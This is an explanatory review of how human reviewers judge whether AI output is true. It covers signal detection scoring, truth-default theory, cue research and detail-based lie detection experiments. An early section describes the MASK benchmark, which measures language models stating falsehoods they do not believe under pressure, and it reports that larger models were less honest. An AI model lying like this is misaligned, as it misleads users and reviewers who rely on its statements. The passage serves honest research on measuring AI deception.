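# Surface cues and content cues in human judgements of whether AI output is true

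## What reviewers are asked to judge and how their judgements are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. Companies and researchers who depend on that text therefore ask human reviewers to judge whether a message is true, mistaken or deceptive, usually without the time or the means to check all of it. A reviewer's judgement may decide whether a customer sees an answer. Developers may also use it in training, so that the next model produces more of what reviewers approved.

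A reviewer who doesn't fully check an AI's answer has to judge it from the answer itself. They can consider whether its claims are detailed, consistent and verifiable. They can also go by how it sounds, which favours confident, tidy answers. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in human speakers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) surveys lie-detection experiments dating back to 1941. Research on AI output is far younger, and the older findings do not transfer to it automatically, because a human liar usually knows the truth and has to hide it, while a language model can produce a falsehood without hiding anything.

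### False, insincere or machine-made

"Can I trust this message?" combines three questions: whether the message is false, whether the speaker believes it, and whether a machine wrote it. The answers vary independently, so a reviewer who switches between the questions will get a meaningless score.

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model asked to draft a press statement puts it at 4%. The statement is false, but whether it is also a lie depends on the model's answers elsewhere. If the model gives 11.4% whenever someone asks plainly, the press statement contradicts its other answers, whereas if it gives 4% every time, it is simply wrong. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell which happened by reading it.

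*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts the model's belief and aims to make the receiver accept it as true. The paper defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pushing it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The researchers first give the model a prompt that provides a reason to state a falsehood. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A second language model reads all the answers and records which value the model commits to in each. Comparing the pressured statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the facts measures accuracy. If the neutral answers disagree, the model is counted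 as having no belief on the matter.

Across 27 models, the computing power spent on training correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates themselves are out of date, but they show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest. The method has limitations, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge. It uses consistency across answers as a proxy for belief, and they wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of measuring it. Even so, the test can assess honesty because it uses other answers from the same model, which a reviewer with a single message doesn't have.

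Judging whether a machine wrote a statement is different from judging whether it is true, since both people and machines write true and false sentences. If a model wrote every message in a review, recognising machine authorship cannot help reviewers separate the true messages from the false ones. In a set that mixes human and machine texts, a reviewer who flags whatever sounds machine-made will score well if the machine texts happen to be false more often than the human ones, and poorly if they are not. Neither score would measure the reviewer's ability to recognise falsehood.

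When reviewers can answer "true", "mistaken" or "deceptive", their answers need two scores. The first measures how well they separated false messages from true ones. The second covers only the false messages and measures how well they separated lies from honest errors. A reviewer who calls an honest error "deceptive" is right that the message is false but wrong about what its source believed, and a single percentage doesn't show this.

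### Content cues, surface cues and checking

A cue is a property of a message that a reviewer can notice and that might bear on the verdict. A content cue is a property of the message's claims, such as how detailed, plausible or checkable they are, or whether they agree with one another. A surface cue is a property of how the message presents those claims, such as its confidence, tone, length, formatting or polish. As a rough test, a cue is a surface cue if it could change when the message is rewritten with every claim kept the same.

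Psychologists usually distinguish verbal from nonverbal behaviour instead, a division that does not match the one between surface and content cues. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) lists amount of detail, clarity, coherence and internal consistency as verbal cues. An editor can make a paragraph clearer without changing its claims, so clarity is a surface cue by the rewriting test, even though it is verbal. A finding that "verbal cues work better" therefore does not prove that content cues do.

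Hedges, which are expressions of uncertainty such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", are awkward to judge because they affect both tone and content. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" sounds less assured than "The bridge opened in 1932" and also makes a weaker claim. If the bridge opened in 1933, the unhedged sentence is false, while the hedged one was a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who marks the hedged version down might be reacting to the tone or to the weaker claim, and an experiment that only adds hedges changes both at once. Whoever sets the truth labels also needs a rule for hedges. Ren and colleagues treat "some people say" as no commitment and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim, but "probably" lies between these extremes. One workable policy is to label the claim as though the hedge were absent and record the hedge separately.

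Word count alone is a surface cue, since three hundred words can repeat one claim or make twenty. But long answers tend to make more claims, so length and detail are hard to separate. If one false claim is enough to label a whole message false, long messages will be labelled false more often because they make more claims. Labelling each claim separately avoids this bias.

An AI may also invent a precise citation, with a named author, year, volume and page numbers, for an article that does not exist. The italics and punctuation are surface cues, but the precision is a content cue because it implies that a particular article exists and supports the point. This content cue is misleading, since the detail makes the claim seem well founded. The same detail also lets a reviewer discover in a minute, by searching a library catalogue, that the article does not exist.

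Searching for the article compares the claim with the world, which is different from reading a cue. Cues are only probabilistically related to truth, as Levine (2018) stresses in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* with the example of vocal pitch. People speak slightly higher on average when they lie, but a rise in someone's voice does not show that they have started lying. A search can also go wrong, through a bad source or a careless query, but its errors have nothing to do with how truthful messages usually look. A reader who notices that a claim could be checked is using a content cue, while one who checks and does not find the article has evidence from outside the message. In ordinary life, people seem to detect lies mostly through outside evidence. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, reports that people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession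 or some piece of evidence, and very few by watching the speaker.

Memory somewhat blurs the distinction between reading cues and checking facts. Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, trace judgements of truth to base rates, feelings and consistency with what a person already remembers. A reviewer who knows when the bridge opened finds "1932" implausible because they have, in effect, checked it against memory. The scoring record should therefore include what reviewers knew about the subject and whether they had access to a search engine. Otherwise the analyst may credit a high score to good cue-reading when it came from recall or an online search.

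### Two numbers for each reviewer

Scoring requires messages already known to be true or false. A reviewer flags a message by judging it false. The hit rate, H, is the share of false messages that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true messages that the reviewer flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, turns these two shares into two more useful numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Each message leaves the reviewer with some impression of falseness, stronger or weaker. False messages leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some true messages seem fishier than some false ones. The reviewer flags whenever the impression passes a threshold. Performance therefore depends on how far apart the two ranges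 lie and on where the threshold sits:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.80) is +0.84. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the average impression from false messages and the average impression from true ones. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is slow to flag messages (trusting), and a negative c means that the reviewer flags them readily (suspicious). Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative in their published values.

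An invented example shows why one number is not enough to score a reviewer. Reviewers A and B each read 100 true and 100 false messages. A flags 40 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. B flags 80 of the false ones and 60 of the true ones. For A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 0.59 and a c of +0.55. The same calculation for B gives the same d′ of 0.59 but a c of −0.55.

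| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False messages flagged (H) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| True messages flagged (F) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy when 50% of messages are false | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when 10% of messages are false | 76% | 44% |
| Flags that are right when 50% are false | 67% | 57% |
| Flags that are right when 10% are false | 18% | 13% |

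Both reviewers are right 60% of the time on the test set, and they are equally good at telling true from false. But their accuracy can differ greatly on a real workload with a different mix of true and false messages, even if each reviewer judges the same way as in the test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are false. A flags 40 of the false messages and 180 of the 900 true ones, and gets 760 verdicts right. B flags 80 of the false messages but also 540 of the true ones, and gets only 440 right.

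Accuracy alone does not show that A is the better reviewer. Somebody who never flagged anything would score 90% on that workload and catch no falsehoods. If a missed falsehood does serious harm and a second look takes little effort, B's 80 catches may well be worth 540 false alarms. The choice between them depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which accuracy does not measure.

The example also shows that c alone does not establish a bias. Truth bias means judging messages true more often than the evidence warrants, and suspicion bias means judging them false or deceptive more often than it warrants. What the evidence warrants depends partly on how common falsehoods are. In the 1,000-message workload, A flags 220 messages when only 100 are false, even though A's positive criterion suggests a tendency to trust. With sensitivity this low and falsehoods this rare, a reviewer who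 wanted only to maximise the share of correct verdicts should flag almost nothing.

Confusing sensitivity with the criterion leads to wrong remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were alarmed when doctors classified the same X-ray differently. The doctors turned out to disagree partly because they had different thresholds. Factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become less ready to report a fault, so remedies meant to sharpen their perception would not address the cause. In a review of AI output, a programme that turned A into B, as training people to look for deception may do, would double the number of falsehoods caught without making anyone better at recognising them.

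The formulas assume that impressions follow a normal curve for both kinds of message, with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the threshold, and A and B might not be equally sensitive after all. True-or-false verdicts alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, but ratings can. If reviewers rate each message on a five-point scale of suspicion, for example, the analyst can draw the line between "flag" and "pass" at four places, compute H and F at each, and see whether the spreads match. The same data give the area under the curve of H against F, which equals the chance that a reviewer shown one false and one true message side by side would pick out the false one. A d′ of 0.59 corresponds to a chance of about 66%.

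Small samples also cause problems. A reviewer who flags all of 10 false messages has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One of the usual corrections adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of messages in each class before dividing. If that reviewer also flagged 2 of 10 true messages, the corrected rates are 0.95 and 0.23, which give a d′ of about 2.4. Advocates of this correction apply it to every reviewer, not just those with extreme rates, so that all the scores remain comparable.

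### How people do without help

The standard baseline for people judging whether others are lying is about 54% accuracy, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It comes from Bond and DePaulo, who pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. They left out studies in which the judges had training, special instructions or technical aids, or already knew the speakers. In a typical experiment, about 41 people each judged 16 messages from strangers, all under a minute long. Judges recognised 61% of the truths but only about 47% of the lies.

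The average d′ was 0.24, less than half that of the invented reviewers above. The pooled rates give a c of roughly +0.17, a mild lean towards belief. People who assess credibility for a living seem to do no better than others (Hartwig and Bond, 2011, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*).

These figures do not appear to depend on watching a face, which matters because most AI output is text. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo compared, people did worst with silent video, and their ability to tell lies from truths did not differ reliably between written transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Bogaard and colleagues tested 246 participants using 28 recorded accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. Accuracy did not differ significantly between reading, listening and watching, and people again judged truths better than lies.

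Bond and DePaulo attribute most of the variation between lie-detection studies to how readily judges said "lie", rather than to how well they told lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths had a correlation of −0.53). A reviewing team that catches more falsehoods than another may therefore only be more willing to call statements false.

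The 54% figure is limited as a predictor because 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw exactly half lies and half truths. Researchers could rely on percentage correct for so long because it tracks d′ almost perfectly when the split is even, but it does not when the split is uneven. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park express overall accuracy as the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, weighted by the share of each. If the pooled rates are applied to a set of statements with 10% lies, accuracy rises to 60%, but only 12% of the statements judged to be lies are lies. This calculation assumes that people keep the same threshold when the mix changes, which they may not do once they notice the change.

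### Why judges lean towards belief

The usual explanation of truth bias is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) proposes that people presume by default that what others tell them is basically honest. They don't consider that a speaker might be lying until something prompts them to, such as a visible motive to deceive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Levine regards this default as sensible, even though it lets an occasional lie through, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would break down if everybody weighed every sentence.

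The idea came from a 1990 experiment in which Levine and a colleague deliberately made participants suspicious. Even the most suspicious group still believed more than it doubted. The simplest form of the theory has trouble explaining this result, because participants who must choose "lie" or "truth" already have the possibility of lying in mind. A presumption of honesty that works by keeping that possibility out of mind therefore cannot fully explain their answers. Levine replies that the theory also predicts when truth bias will persist after people stop presuming honesty by default.

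In Street's adaptive lie detector theory, the main rival explanation, people who find too little in a statement itself make an informed guess from what they know about the situation, including how often people in it lie. Masip and Herrero (2017), in *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, tested this with short written stories in which one piece of evidence suggested that the main character was lying and another that they were honest. In stories about crimes, police officers answered "lying" 38% of the time and students 32%, but the groups did not differ in stories about private matters such as infidelity. Officers seem to doubt more where their work has taught them to expect lies, which a single universal default does not explain. The gap is small, though, and even the officers believed the character more often than not.

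Bond and DePaulo offer a third explanation. People condemn other people's lies more than their own, so they hesitate to call a statement a lie because that means calling its author a liar. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports behaviour consistent with this explanation. Its 373 participants judged whether people's written statements were truthful, aided by what they believed was an AI lie detector. They departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was "deceptive". Loconte and colleagues point to the truth default, the social consequences of accusing someone, and participants' inflated opinion of their own skill.

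The explanations make different predictions for AI output. If reviewers lean towards belief because accusing a person is unpleasant, the lean should weaken when the speaker is a machine. If they are guessing from experience, it should depend on how reliable they have found the model. Levine describes his theory in IAI's *When to believe lies* as an attempt to make sense of research on deception between humans, and none of these experiments had a machine as the speaker. There is still some reason to expect a lean towards belief. Brashier and Marsh describe a general bias to accept incoming claims, which they explain by the fact that most claims people meet are true. This bias does not require a speaker who might be lying.

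### Diagnostic cues and used cues

A cue is diagnostic if it differs between true and false messages, and it is used if it affects reviewers' verdicts. A cue can be either one without being the other. Accuracy could be low because reviewers rely on the wrong cues or because few cues are diagnostic.

Hartwig and Bond tried to decide between these using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which places cues between the speaker and the judge. For each cue, they collected two correlations, one with actual deception and one with judges' verdicts of deception. A positive correlation means that more of the cue goes with lying in the first case, and with a verdict of lying in the second.

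| Cue | Correlation with verdicts of deception | Correlation with actual deception |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Statement seems plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Speaker sounds uncertain | +0.43 | +0.14 |
| Speaker averts gaze | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Length of response | −0.12 | −0.04 |

Judges relied on apparent competence more than on almost any other cue, but it was barely related to actual deception. The estimate for actual deception rests on just three studies with 90 speakers. The mismatch was smaller for amount of detail, a content cue, which correlated at −0.37 with verdicts and −0.20 with actual deception.

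Judges mostly interpret cues in the right direction, which surprised the field. Across 57 cues, those that judges associated with lying tended to be the ones that did accompany it (a correlation of 0.59), and Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people reliably interpreted the wrong way. But people treat weak cues as if they were strong. The average strength of a cue's link was 0.25 with verdicts and 0.09 with actual deception.

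The lens model also splits accuracy into factors. Accuracy, as a correlation between verdicts and the truth, equals the predictability of deception from the cues, times the predictability of verdicts from the cues, times the match between those two sets of predictions:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The match of 0.93 is nearly perfect, so raising it to 1 would lift accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. The low figure is 0.36, the highest accuracy a judge could reach by weighing every measured cue ideally and with complete consistency. In studies of other kinds of judgement, the corresponding figure averages 0.80. Hartwig and Bond conclude that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve accuracy more than teaching judges which cues to trust.

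The 0.93 deserves some caution because they inferred it from the other three figures, assuming that errors in predicting lies and errors in predicting verdicts are unrelated. If those errors correlate as they do in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which leaves more room for wrong cues to do harm. The 0.36 covers only the cues that researchers thought to code. The main finding holds despite both limitations, but it concerns human speakers, and whether a cue is diagnostic depends on who produces the messages. A reviewer who judges language models by the cues they use for people may find that those cues no longer indicate the same things.

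The cues reviewers say they use can differ from both the cues that influence their verdicts and the cues that indicate whether a statement is true. In a survey of 58 countries cited by Hartwig and Bond, averted gaze was the most common belief about liars in 51 of them, yet 30 other cues in Hartwig and Bond's own data had a stronger link with verdicts. Bogaard and colleagues asked participants about 17 verbal cues, 10 of which earlier research had found to be diagnostic. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the 10, coherence and inconsistency. They split almost evenly on amount of detail, with 35% expecting less from liars and 37% expecting more, although judges in the pooled experiments were more likely to believe detailed statements. Asking reviewers which cues they use therefore shows what they believe about their judgements. Finding out which cues they actually use requires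 measuring or varying the cues in each message and checking whether the verdicts change with them.

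## Content cues that separate true from false human accounts

Much of the research on content cues concerns people describing something they did or saw. Psychologists have reason to expect true and false accounts of this kind to differ, because a liar has to invent the account rather than remember the event.

### Why real memories should leave more detail

The German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, who assessed children's testimony in criminal cases, argued that accounts of real memories differ in content and quality from invented ones. This idea, known as the Undeutsch hypothesis, is the basis of Criteria-Based Content Analysis, in which a trained assessor checks a statement for 19 criteria. Some criteria concern the whole account, such as whether it is coherent. Others are features typical of ordinary remembering, such as fragments of conversation, details irrelevant to the story, spontaneous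 corrections and admissions of having forgotten something. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (Sporer and Ulatowska, 2021) describes a 1999 ruling in which Germany's supreme court told expert witnesses to follow guidelines based on the method.

Reality Monitoring began as a theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from things they only imagined. Memories of real events contain more sensory, spatial and temporal information, so lie researchers reasoned that truthful accounts should contain more of it too. For example, someone who lies about going to a bus stop to look for a stranger has to invent details that a person who went could remember, such as how many people were sitting there and what they said.

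The verifiability approach starts instead from the liar's strategy. Liars want to seem forthcoming, but an investigator could check any name, place or time they give. They should therefore avoid checkable details and, according to the research summary in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), substitute vague claims and irrelevant details.

These theories cover fewer cases than the general claim that true messages are more detailed. The argument from memory applies to accounts of events, so it gives no reason to expect sincere opinions to be more detailed than insincere ones. The argument from strategy applies only when the speaker knows the claim is false and worries about being caught. Neither argument implies that an honest mistake will lack detail. A witness who remembers a real conversation but puts it on the wrong day can still describe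 the rest of it from memory.

### How large the differences are

Psychologists often report the strength of a cue as d, the difference between the cue's average in lies and its average in truths, measured in standard deviations. If the cue is normally distributed with the same spread in lies and truths, and half the messages are lies, someone who used only that cue, with the best possible threshold, would be right in a proportion Φ(d/2) of cases. Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given value. This formula makes the literature much easier to read, and *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare methods.

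The table below applies it to estimates from several meta-analyses. Hartwig and Bond give correlations (r), which convert to d as 2r/√(1 − r²). The estimate for detail in alibis comes from a later meta-analysis cited in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024).

| Cue | Size of difference (d) | Accuracy from this cue alone | Reported by |
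|---|---|---|---|
| Averted gaze | 0.10 | 52% | Hartwig and Bond |
| Plausibility | 0.22 | 54% | Hartwig and Bond |
| Average content criterion, adults | 0.25 | 55% | Sporer and Ulatowska |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.28 | 56% | Hartwig and Bond |
| Higher pitch of voice | 0.28 | 56% | Hartwig and Bond |
| Average content criterion, children | 0.40 | 58% | Sporer and Ulatowska |
| Amount of detail, all kinds of lie | 0.41 | 58% | Hartwig and Bond |
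| Verifiable details | 0.49 | 60% | Loconte and colleagues |
| Amount of detail, alibis | 0.94 | 68% | Lob and colleagues |

The exact values depend on the averaging method. Hartwig and Bond took their data on actual deception from *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which reported effect sizes of 0.30 for detail and 0.03 for averted gaze. The median was only 0.10 across the 88 cues whose effect sizes it could estimate.

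Detail is a strong cue to whether an alibi is true. In other accounts, content cues are only modestly better than delivery cues. Sounding uncertain separates adult liars from truth-tellers about as well as the average content criterion does, so surface cues have some value for judging human speakers. Hedges are especially hard to interpret, because an uncertain manner is associated with lying, while Criteria-Based Content Analysis counts an admission such as "I can't remember what he was wearing" as a sign of truth.

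Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers. Sporer and Ulatowska object that the 2003 meta-analysis included only six studies with any of the content criteria and four with any Reality Monitoring criteria, and that critics who rely on it therefore underrate content. But they also warn that small samples and selective publication have probably inflated both the older and the newer estimates. Lob and colleagues cite simulations in which detail was the only cue whose apparent strength did not look like a product of publication bias and weak studies.

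### Nine experiments on judging detail alone

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would distinguish true from false accounts better if they judged only how detailed an account was, instead of weighing everything. It defined detailedness as the degree to which a message describes people, places, actions, objects, events and their timing, and seems complete, concrete or striking.

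In the first experiment, students read handwritten accounts in which other students described what they had been doing on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Half the writers told the truth. The other half had just acted out the theft of an exam and pretended to have been there on ordinary business. Some readers rated each account from "totally deceitful" (−100) to "totally truthful" (+100), using any cue they liked. The rest rated only how verifiable it was, and nobody told them that the study was about lying. Later experiments used ratings of how detailed the accounts were instead of how verifiable, and varied the material.

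| Study | Participants | Material | Comparison group | Single-cue group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Handwritten alibis in Dutch | Free judgement: d = 0.10 | Verifiability: d = 0.89 |
| 2 and 3 | 338 | Same alibis | Free judgement: d = 0.06 | Detail: d = 1.11; verifiability: d = 1.05 |
| 4 | 192 | Interview transcripts in German | Free judgement: d = 0.01 | Detail: d = 0.75 |
| 5 | 150 | Dutch alibis again | None | Detail: d = 0.97 if told the purpose, 1.02 if not |
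| 6 | 4 interviewers | 44 live interviews | None | Detail with cut-off: 79% correct |
| 7 | 171 | 12 videos from Study 6 | Averted gaze: d = 0.21 | Detail: d = 1.73 |
| 8 | 99 | Transcripts from Study 6 | Four cues: 58.9% was the score to beat; they reached 54.3% | Detail: 58.9% |
| 9 | 382 | Shortened transcripts from Study 6 | Four cues: 59.1% | Detail with cut-off: 66.4% |

People who judged freely could not tell true accounts from false ones, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. In Studies 2 and 3, these participants scored true accounts 27 on average and false ones 25. Participants who rated detail gave the true accounts an average of 37 and the false ones 15. Study 2 did not reliably show the predicted difference on its own, so the researchers ran Study 3 with about twice as many participants and pooled the results.

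The large values of d in this table are not comparable with those for individual cues above. Each is the average gap between a participant's ratings of truths and lies, divided by how much that gap varied between participants. A value of 1.11 means that most participants rated the truths as more detailed, but it is a poor guide to how often a given verdict would be right.

Verschuere and colleagues averaged the ratings of each account across participants, found the cut-off that best separated true from false accounts in one study, and applied it to the other. This method classified 65–67% of the accounts correctly using ratings of detail and 69–70% using ratings of verifiability, compared with 50–52% for free judgements of truthfulness. A single reviewer would probably do worse, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

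Two of the experiments ruled out simple explanations. Participants in the early studies did not know they were helping to detect lies, and knowing this might have brought back their stereotypes about liars. In Study 5, half the participants were told, and it made little difference. Study 7 tested whether concentrating on any one cue would help, and rating how often speakers looked away was almost useless.

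Study 6 came closest to a working procedure. Interviewers asked students to describe the last half hour in as much detail as possible, encouraged them to talk for ten minutes, and then rated the account from 0 to 10. They judged accounts rated six or more as true and those rated five or less as false. This classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies correctly. Signal detection sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, against 0.24 in the usual lie-detection experiment, and bias (c) was about +0.46, which means the rule favoured judging accounts true.

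That result is promising but rests on 44 interviews, and the conditions suited the cue because the truth-tellers were able and willing to give specifics and the interviewers pressed everyone for more detail. The threshold of six was an informed guess that split the scale roughly in half. A two-sentence statement might score below six whether or not it was true.

### One cue or a fixed rule

Verschuere and colleagues attribute the improvement to simplicity, arguing that people do better with one good cue than with several. Studies 8 and 9 tested this by having some participants rate four cues, including detail, before judging whether an account was true. The single-cue group was more accurate in both studies, but the comparisons were flawed.

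In Study 8 the additional cues were emotion, unexpected complications and admitted lapses of memory. Participants learned that truths typically contain more of all three. But trained coders had found exactly as many admitted lapses in the false transcripts as in the true ones, so one of the four cues did not help to tell them apart. Study 9 replaced it with spontaneous corrections, which did differ. It also gave the single-cue group the cut-off of six, while the four-cue group had to combine its ratings without one. The single-cue group's advantage in Study 9 could therefore have come from using one cue or from having the cut-off.

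Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, ran the missing comparison with 549 new participants. Those who used detail with the cut-off were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who used four cues and 62.4% for those who used detail without a cut-off. The replication found an advantage in the same direction as Study 9, but less than half as large, and did not confirm Study 8.

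Using one cue did not by itself beat using several. Of the two single-cue groups, the one told how to convert a rating into a verdict scored almost five points higher. The replication had no group that judged freely, so it did not test the larger finding of the earlier experiments. It does suggest that a review form that asks for a rating of detail but leaves the verdict to the reviewer would lose part of the benefit.

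### When behaviour distracts from content

Reviewers who focus on content may still notice other cues. Lob and colleagues examined this with interviews from Study 6. In their first experiment, 109 participants read or watched 12 statements. Those who applied the detail rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those who judged freely. Text had no clear advantage over video (58.2% against 55.1%), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

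The researchers then chose videos in which the speakers' behaviour would mislead anyone who believed that liars look away. In this set, the truth-tellers averted their gaze 80% of the time and the liars 29%. In a neutral set, both groups averted their gaze a little over half the time. Two experiments used these videos, one with 88 students and the other with 143.

| Method | Neutral set | Misleading set |
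|---|---|---|
| Detail rule, second experiment | 83.5% | 59.5% |
| Free judgement, second experiment | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Detail rule, third experiment | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Free judgement, third experiment | about 58% | 39.4% |
| Gaze rule, third experiment | 52.2% | 19.0% |

The neutral figure for free judgement in the third experiment follows from the group averages.

Lob and colleagues conclude that strongly misleading behaviour partly undermines the detail rule, even among people who follow it. Participants followed the rule in 92–97% of cases, so any distraction must have affected how they rated detail, not how they used that rating to reach a verdict. They may have rated accounts as less detailed when the speaker looked shifty.

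The rule may also have done worse on the misleading set because detail was a weaker cue there. The original interviewers had given its truths an average of 6.5 for detail and its lies 4.5, compared with 7.0 and 3.0 in the neutral set. Some liars in the misleading set gave detailed accounts, and a rule based on detail would misclassify them even if the reader never saw a face. With only eight videos in each set, a couple of such liars are enough to lower the score considerably. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the drop was due to distraction.

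All of this research relies on a narrow range of accounts, drawn from three collections in which students describe a short errand on campus. Studies 6 to 9 and all three experiments by Lob and colleagues use one collection, and the earlier studies use the other two. Hundreds of participants have judged these accounts, but adding participants does not show that the rule works on other accounts. Sporer and Ulatowska argue that deception researchers should put more effort into sampling messages, because studies differ far more in how detectable the speakers are than in how skilled the judges are.

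### Weak cues or wrong ones

People who judged freely failed to tell true accounts from false ones, even though detail was a strong cue in those accounts. This seems to contradict Hartwig and Bond, who concluded in 2011 that people mostly rely on reasonable cues and fail because the cues are weak.

Hartwig and Bond have fairly strong evidence for this. Besides comparing averages across studies, they examined 25 samples in which researchers had measured how the same cues related both to actual lying and to people's judgements that someone was lying. Cues associated with lying tended to be associated with those judgements too, with a pooled correlation of 0.72. The correlation was positive in 22 of the 25 samples, and people were more accurate in samples where it was higher. After Hartwig and Bond allowed for the general tendency to overrate cues, only one of 57, arm movements, still stood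 out as misused.

The two findings can both be right because they describe different material. Hartwig and Bond averaged over many kinds of lies, most of which offered only weak cues. In the accounts that Verschuere and colleagues used, trained coders found differences in detail of 0.69 to 1.71 standard deviations. An average over mostly weak cues can easily hide the occasional case in which people miss a strong one.

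Hartwig and Bond's lens-model equation also suggests that people would improve their accuracy more by applying cues consistently than by choosing better ones. Choosing cues perfectly would barely raise accuracy, while applying them with perfect consistency would raise it from 0.21 to 0.33. The 0.33 is an upper limit, since some of the apparent inconsistency may reflect cues that nobody measured.

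This fits the experiments with the cut-off. In the first experiment by Lob and colleagues, 54% of the participants who judged text freely and 70% of those who judged video freely said they had used detail as a cue, but they were still barely better than chance. Many people apparently already notice the right cue but combine it with others or apply it inconsistently from one message to the next.

Wrong cues can still reduce accuracy. In the third experiment, people who judged the misleading videos freely were right only 39.4% of the time, which is below chance and hard to explain unless something about the speakers misled them. But the second experiment used the same videos and found no such drop, and the researchers had to select speakers unusually carefully to produce it. In ordinary samples, gaze is nearly unrelated to lying, so relying on it adds random error but doesn't make people wrong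 more often than right.

People are often wrong about which verbal cues separate lies from truth. Bogaard and colleagues found that their participants recognised only 2 of 10 diagnostic cues. In the same study, 60% expected liars to correct themselves more than truth-tellers do, and 51% expected liars to tell their stories in a more jumbled order, though earlier research treats both as signs of truth. Many people seem to expect an honest account to be tidier than real memories are. The score of 2 out of 10 is not a stable measure of public knowledge, since students and police officers scored 6 in an earlier study by two of the same researchers.

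Knowing more of the cues helped very little. Participants with more accurate beliefs about the cues gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of 0.136), but their ratings of invented accounts were no lower. When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the link between accurate beliefs and accurate judgements was not statistically significant for either kind of account. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that this is because most established verbal cues are signs of truth. Their presence is a reason to believe an account, but they could be missing because the speaker is lying, remembers poorly or says little.

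The true and invented accounts may also have differed too little for knowledge of the cues to help. Participants judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies correctly, a d′ of about zero. Knowing the cues also falls short of practice in using them, and according to a meta-analysis that Sporer and Ulatowska cite, training in content cues improves accuracy more than training in nonverbal ones.

This suggests that lecturing reviewers on the right cues is not worthwhile by itself. There is better evidence for giving them a definition of the cue, a rating scale and a fixed threshold, provided that the cue is known to separate true from false in the kind of messages they are reviewing.

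### How far trained classifiers get

A computer applies the same rule every time, so its accuracy can be used to estimate how much information the messages contain, without the errors that inconsistent judgement adds. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers had predicted deception statistically from two or more cues. They estimated that the resulting equations would classify new lies and truths with about 68% accuracy. This figure hardly changed with the speaker's motivation, the setting or the emotion involved, which counts against the common objection that laboratory lies are unusually hard to detect because little is at stake.

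Much of that accuracy came from a single cue in each sample. The strongest cue's correlation with deception averaged 0.43, compared with 0.52 for all the cues together. This partly supports the case for simplicity, but researchers could identify the strongest cue only after seeing which messages were lies, whereas a reviewer has to choose it beforehand.

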